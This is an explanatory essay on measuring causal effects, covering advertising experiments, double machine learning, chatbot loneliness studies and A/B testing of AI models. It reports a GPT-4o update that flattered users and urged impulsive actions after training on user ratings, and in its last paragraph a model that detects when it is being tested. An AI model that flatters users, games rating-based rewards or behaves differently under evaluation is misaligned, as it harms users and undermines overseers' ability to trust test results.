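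The usual check on matching would not have caught these errors, because it can't detect differences in unrecorded variables. After matching, people who had seen the adverts closely resembled those who hadn't on the recorded variables, which analysts often take as a sign that a comparison is fair. For Campaign 9, Gordon and colleagues calculated that removing the bias would require a new variable with five to ten times the explanatory power of all the recorded variables combined.

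### More data and a better method

Fifteen campaigns is a small sample, and methods have improved since. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the comparison with 663 Facebook experiments from late 2019 and early 2020, more than 5,000 recorded features, and a newer method, double machine learning.

Double machine learning uses two predictive models. One estimates e(X), the chance that a person with features X sees the advert, and the other estimates g(X), the chance that this person buys without seeing it. With Y as 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise, and N₁ as the number of people who saw the advert, a standard version is

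effect = (1/N₁) × { Σ [Y − g(X)] over people who saw it − Σ [e(X) / (1 − e(X))] × [Y − g(X)] over people who didn't }.

The first sum counts how many more purchases people made after seeing the advert than the model predicted. The second corrects for errors in those predictions, as a validation sample corrects a grader. It uses people who didn't see the advert, giving more weight to those who most resembled the people who did. The analyst splits the data so that each model only makes predictions for people whose records it wasn't trained on. Otherwise, a model that had memorised its training data would look more accurate than it is.

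The median lifts were still far too high:

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Stratified matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning came closer to the experimental results than the unadjusted comparison did in about four-fifths of cases, but its estimates still differed significantly from those results in 75% of the 1,673 comparisons. Random noise probably doesn't explain the gap between the medians, because it should push about as many estimates down as up.

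Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the method. Facebook runs an auction each time it can show someone an advert, and it doesn't normally keep all the information that decided the result, because storing it would be very expensive. Data retention limits also affected the study. An earlier version covered 850 experiments, but Facebook no longer had the individual records for some of them by the time the researchers added double machine learning.

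AI companies can sometimes avoid this problem because they write the rules that decide which model answers a request. If they record everything the rule uses, an analyst can adjust for it. They can also make the rule partly random and record the probabilities. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) relies on this approach. For example, if a router sends 70% of a certain kind of chat to the new version, the analyst weights those chats by 1/0.7 and the others by 1/0.3, as Pinterest does with its samples. If software changes these probabilities in response to earlier results, the records depend on each other, and the usual margins of error need correcting. When users choose the version or feature themselves, the company has no probabilities to record.

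A company can also use past experiments to improve its estimates for cases where it hasn't run an experiment. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) used 2,226 Meta experiments to learn how features of a campaign relate to its measured effect. For campaigns left out of the training data, its predictions explained 88% of the variation in effect per dollar. The industry's usual method, which credits a sale to the last advert the buyer clicked in the seven days before it, explained 19%.

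The two methods differed much less in the decisions they led to. The new method led to a different decision from the experiment in 8% to 12% of campaigns, and the last-click method did so in 12% to 20%. An estimate can be badly wrong and still lead to the right decision about whether to run a campaign. An AI company could likewise learn which easily collected signals predict harm, but it would need many past experiments that had measured harm, and the pattern might not hold for a new kind of model.

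### Do voice chats make people more emotional?

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined logs with an experiment. They first ran 25 automated classifiers on 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024 to find signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "honey". Most of these signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text ones.

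In the experiment, researchers chose who used voice. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the four-week study, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Chance put each person in one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of ChatGPT with three kinds of task:

| ChatGPT version | Daily task |
|---|---|
| Text only | Personal topics, such as a treasured memory |
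| Voice with a neutral, professional manner | Non-personal topics, such as budgeting |
| Voice with a more engaging manner | No set topic |

Under these conditions, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. The chatbot's own messages showed more signs of emotion in text than in either voice version. They concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, which would explain the gap in the logs.

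That is the most likely explanation, but the two studies differ in other ways. The logs included an older voice mode that the experiment left out, and the researchers wrote special instructions for both of the experiment's voices. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and most had to discuss a set topic. People in the voice conditions could also switch to text, which would make the groups more alike. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of offering voice to people who mostly hadn't chosen it. Voice could still make conversations more emotional for people who like it.

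Most recruits also didn't finish. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but dropout may have made them less so. The smallest condition kept 99 people and the average was 109, so if the groups began at the same size, the dropout rates were probably similar. Even so, different kinds of people may have left each condition.

### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the experiment. The most worrying result was that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, socialised less, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and showed more problematic use, even after adjustment for their starting scores.

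The link between heavier ChatGPT use and less socialising came from a randomised trial, but it is observational because participants decided how long to chat. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.7. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), so isolation may have led to some of the heavier use. The correlation between use and the change in socialising was −0.22, so use accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change even if the whole link is causal.

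Adjusting for starting scores doesn't remove the effects of events during the study. Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants have a bad month, which raises their loneliness by 0.5 points on the study's four-point scale. If 40% of them become heavy users, compared with 10% of everyone else, heavy users will finish about 0.12 points lonelier on average than other participants, even if chatting has no effect.

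Another weakness is that the researchers first measured emotional dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so the starting scores for these may already include some of the chatbot's effect.

OpenAI's logs and surveys showed a similar pattern. Phang and colleagues followed people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day. These users' conversations contained more emotional signs than those of randomly chosen voice users, and a small minority accounted for much of the total. But this second observational result adds little evidence of cause and effect, because lonely people may chat for longer whether or not they have been recruited for a study, and that confounder could explain both results.

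#### Adjusting for a result of the experiment

Amount of use also complicates the randomised comparisons. Participants using text chatted for an average of 4.4 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for those using the neutral voice and 6.2 for those using the engaging voice. The version of ChatGPT therefore changed how long people chatted, but the main analysis adjusted for chatting time. After that adjustment, people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text.

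Adjusting for chatting time can undo some of the benefit of randomisation. Text users who chat for six minutes a day are unusually keen for their group, while that amount is typical among engaging-voice users, so comparing people with equal chatting time compares different kinds of people. The adjustment also removes any effect that voice has through longer use. An unadjusted comparison of everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text would avoid both problems and answer the more practical question of what happens when a company offers voice.

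An analyst also could not use the extra time that voice users spent chatting to estimate how chatting more affects loneliness, because voice may affect loneliness in other ways. For instance, people may enjoy hearing it.

#### Randomising the amount of use

Researchers could ask a random half of heavy users to chat less, which would be easier to justify than asking light users to chat more. If the half who were asked chatted 10 minutes less a day than the other half and finished 0.1 points less lonely, each daily minute of chatting would add 0.01 points of loneliness. This is the same calculation as dividing the advertising effect by the 37% who saw an advert, and it makes a similar assumption, that the request affects loneliness only through chatting time.

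Such a trial could be fairly small. To detect a difference *d* between two averages, each group needs 15.7 × SD² / d² people, where SD is the standard deviation. Loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start of the study, so detecting a difference of 0.1 points would take about 930 people per group. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.88, adjusting for the starting score would reduce this to about 210.

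The trial should also include people who don't use a chatbot. Participants in the OpenAI–MIT study became slightly less lonely on average, but the study had no such group, so Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT, holidays or the time of year caused the change.

### How OpenAI tested a sycophantic model and released it

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on April 25, changed the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

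Before the release, OpenAI had run an A/B test with a small number of users, comparing the versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the new version, and the company's offline evaluations, which test a model without real users, generally looked good too. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh this vague impression against the positive results, and it decided to release the update.

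Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the randomisation failed. Let T be 1 if a user likes a reply and H be 1 if the reply is sycophantic. An A/B test that records only ratings estimates E[T(1)] − E[T(0)], the new version's effect on ratings. Sycophancy can rise along with ratings, but the test does not estimate E[H(1)] − E[H(0)], the new version's effect on sycophancy.

Suppose the update doubles the share of sycophantic replies from 5% to 10%. If users give a thumbs-up to 88% of sycophantic replies and 80% of others, the overall thumbs-up rate rises from 80.4% to 80.8%, so the model scores better because it is more sycophantic. The assumption that users rate sycophantic replies more highly is realistic, since Claude's users gave more thumbs-up than average in conversations with potential for distorted beliefs.

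More data would only have made the mistake more convincing. By the standard formula, detecting the rise in thumbs-up would take about 153,000 ratings per version, while detecting the rise in sycophancy would take only about 430 graded conversations per version, assuming correct labels. OpenAI could have detected the increase in sycophancy by grading a random sample of conversations from each arm of its test, as long as people checked some of the labels in both arms.

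#### Using the same ratings to train and to test

OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards used to train the new version. It believes the changes in the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

Ratings are a noisy measure of how good a reply is, partly because people like to be agreed with. Training on ratings therefore rewards a model for agreeing with users. If the company then tests the model with ratings too, it will mistake the extra agreement for an improvement. A second measure is useful only if its errors differ from those in the ratings. One example is a sycophancy grader that the company didn't use in training.

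Ratings in an A/B test also have a missing-data problem. Users are randomly assigned a version, but they choose whether to leave a rating. If a flattering model makes satisfied users more likely to leave one, its share of thumbs-up can rise even if the same number of people are satisfied. Comparing the number of thumbs-up per user assigned to each version would not fix this. Grading a random sample of conversations would, since users wouldn't choose which ones were graded.

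#### Which change was responsible?

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially thought they may have caused the problem together. Restoring the old version reversed all the changes at once, so it couldn't show which combination had caused the problem.

To investigate, OpenAI could have trained eight versions, one for each combination of these three changes, and had them answer the same stored conversations. If sycophancy rose only when the new feedback reward and memory were both present, separate tests of each change would have missed it. OpenAI doesn't report running this eight-version test. It says that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence of a broad increase.

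After the incident, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said it would block a launch over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. These changes can help with harms that someone has already thought of. To detect other harms, the company will still depend on testers' impressions and user reports after release.

### Rare harms and long delays

Even a study that measures the right harm may have too few conversations to detect a change if the harm is rare. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations. Detecting a 20% rise from that rate would require grading about 560,000 conversations per version. If the grader caught 80% of cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, the number would rise to about 1.7 million.

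A test large enough for a company to be reasonably sure of detecting a 20% rise could itself do harm. If the rise were real, 560,000 conversations with the new version would include about 86 more severe cases than the same number with the old one. Having both versions answer stored conversations avoids this, but doesn't show how users would react.

An A/B test that lasts a few days also can't measure slower harms, such as dependence that develops over months. Phang and colleagues think that even 28 days may be too short. A company could keep a small random group of users on the old version for longer, but it would have to withhold any improvements from them, including safety fixes.

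Consent is another difficulty. Phang and colleagues believe that ChatGPT users should be told about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and agree to take part. People who agree may be more resilient than those who don't, and may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. It is also unclear which experiments require this consent. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o looked like a routine product test, but it compared two personalities that could affect people's wellbeing in different ways.

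### When the groups affect each other or stop being comparable

Most analyses of experiments assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. When it does, statisticians call this interference. Gordon and colleagues considered it unlikely to matter much for online adverts. It is more of a concern for chatbots, because co-workers share answers and family members may share an account. If a chatbot convinces someone in the treatment group of a conspiracy theory, that person may convince a friend in the control group, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

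A company can reduce interference by assigning whole workplaces or households to one version, but it then needs a larger sample. With 50 people in each workplace and a correlation of 0.05 between the outcomes of people in the same workplace, the company needs about 3.5 times as many people as it would if it assigned them individually.

An algorithm can also make the groups different after the experiment starts. Burtch, Moakler and Gordon (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, compared two kinds of test at Meta. In 3,204 tests that compared people eligible to see a campaign with a group that saw none of it, they found no meaningful difference between the audiences. In 181,890 A/B tests between versions of an advert, the audiences clearly differed, because Meta's software shows each version to the people predicted to respond to it. An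 advertiser learns which version does better in practice, but not whether the advert or its audience caused the difference.

The same thing could happen if an AI company tests two models and uses a router to direct conversations between them. If the router sends distressed users more often to the model it scores as more caring, that model may appear to cause more harm. The company should compare users by the model they were originally assigned, including those the router sent elsewhere.

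Some outcomes never reach the company's records. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) points out that an advertising platform's own experiments count only the sales the platform can observe. An AI company likewise won't usually know whether a user followed bad medical advice or lost touch with friends. The OpenAI–MIT study used questionnaires for this reason, though people don't always describe their feelings accurately.

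### Tests without real users

Offline tests avoid many of these problems, because researchers can repeat them freely without exposing anyone to harm. But the results may hold only under test conditions. Transformer, an AI news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra detects when it is being tested, which makes it hard to know whether good behaviour in a test would carry over to real use. Randomly assigning the test questions wouldn't help, because the model could detect a test under every condition.
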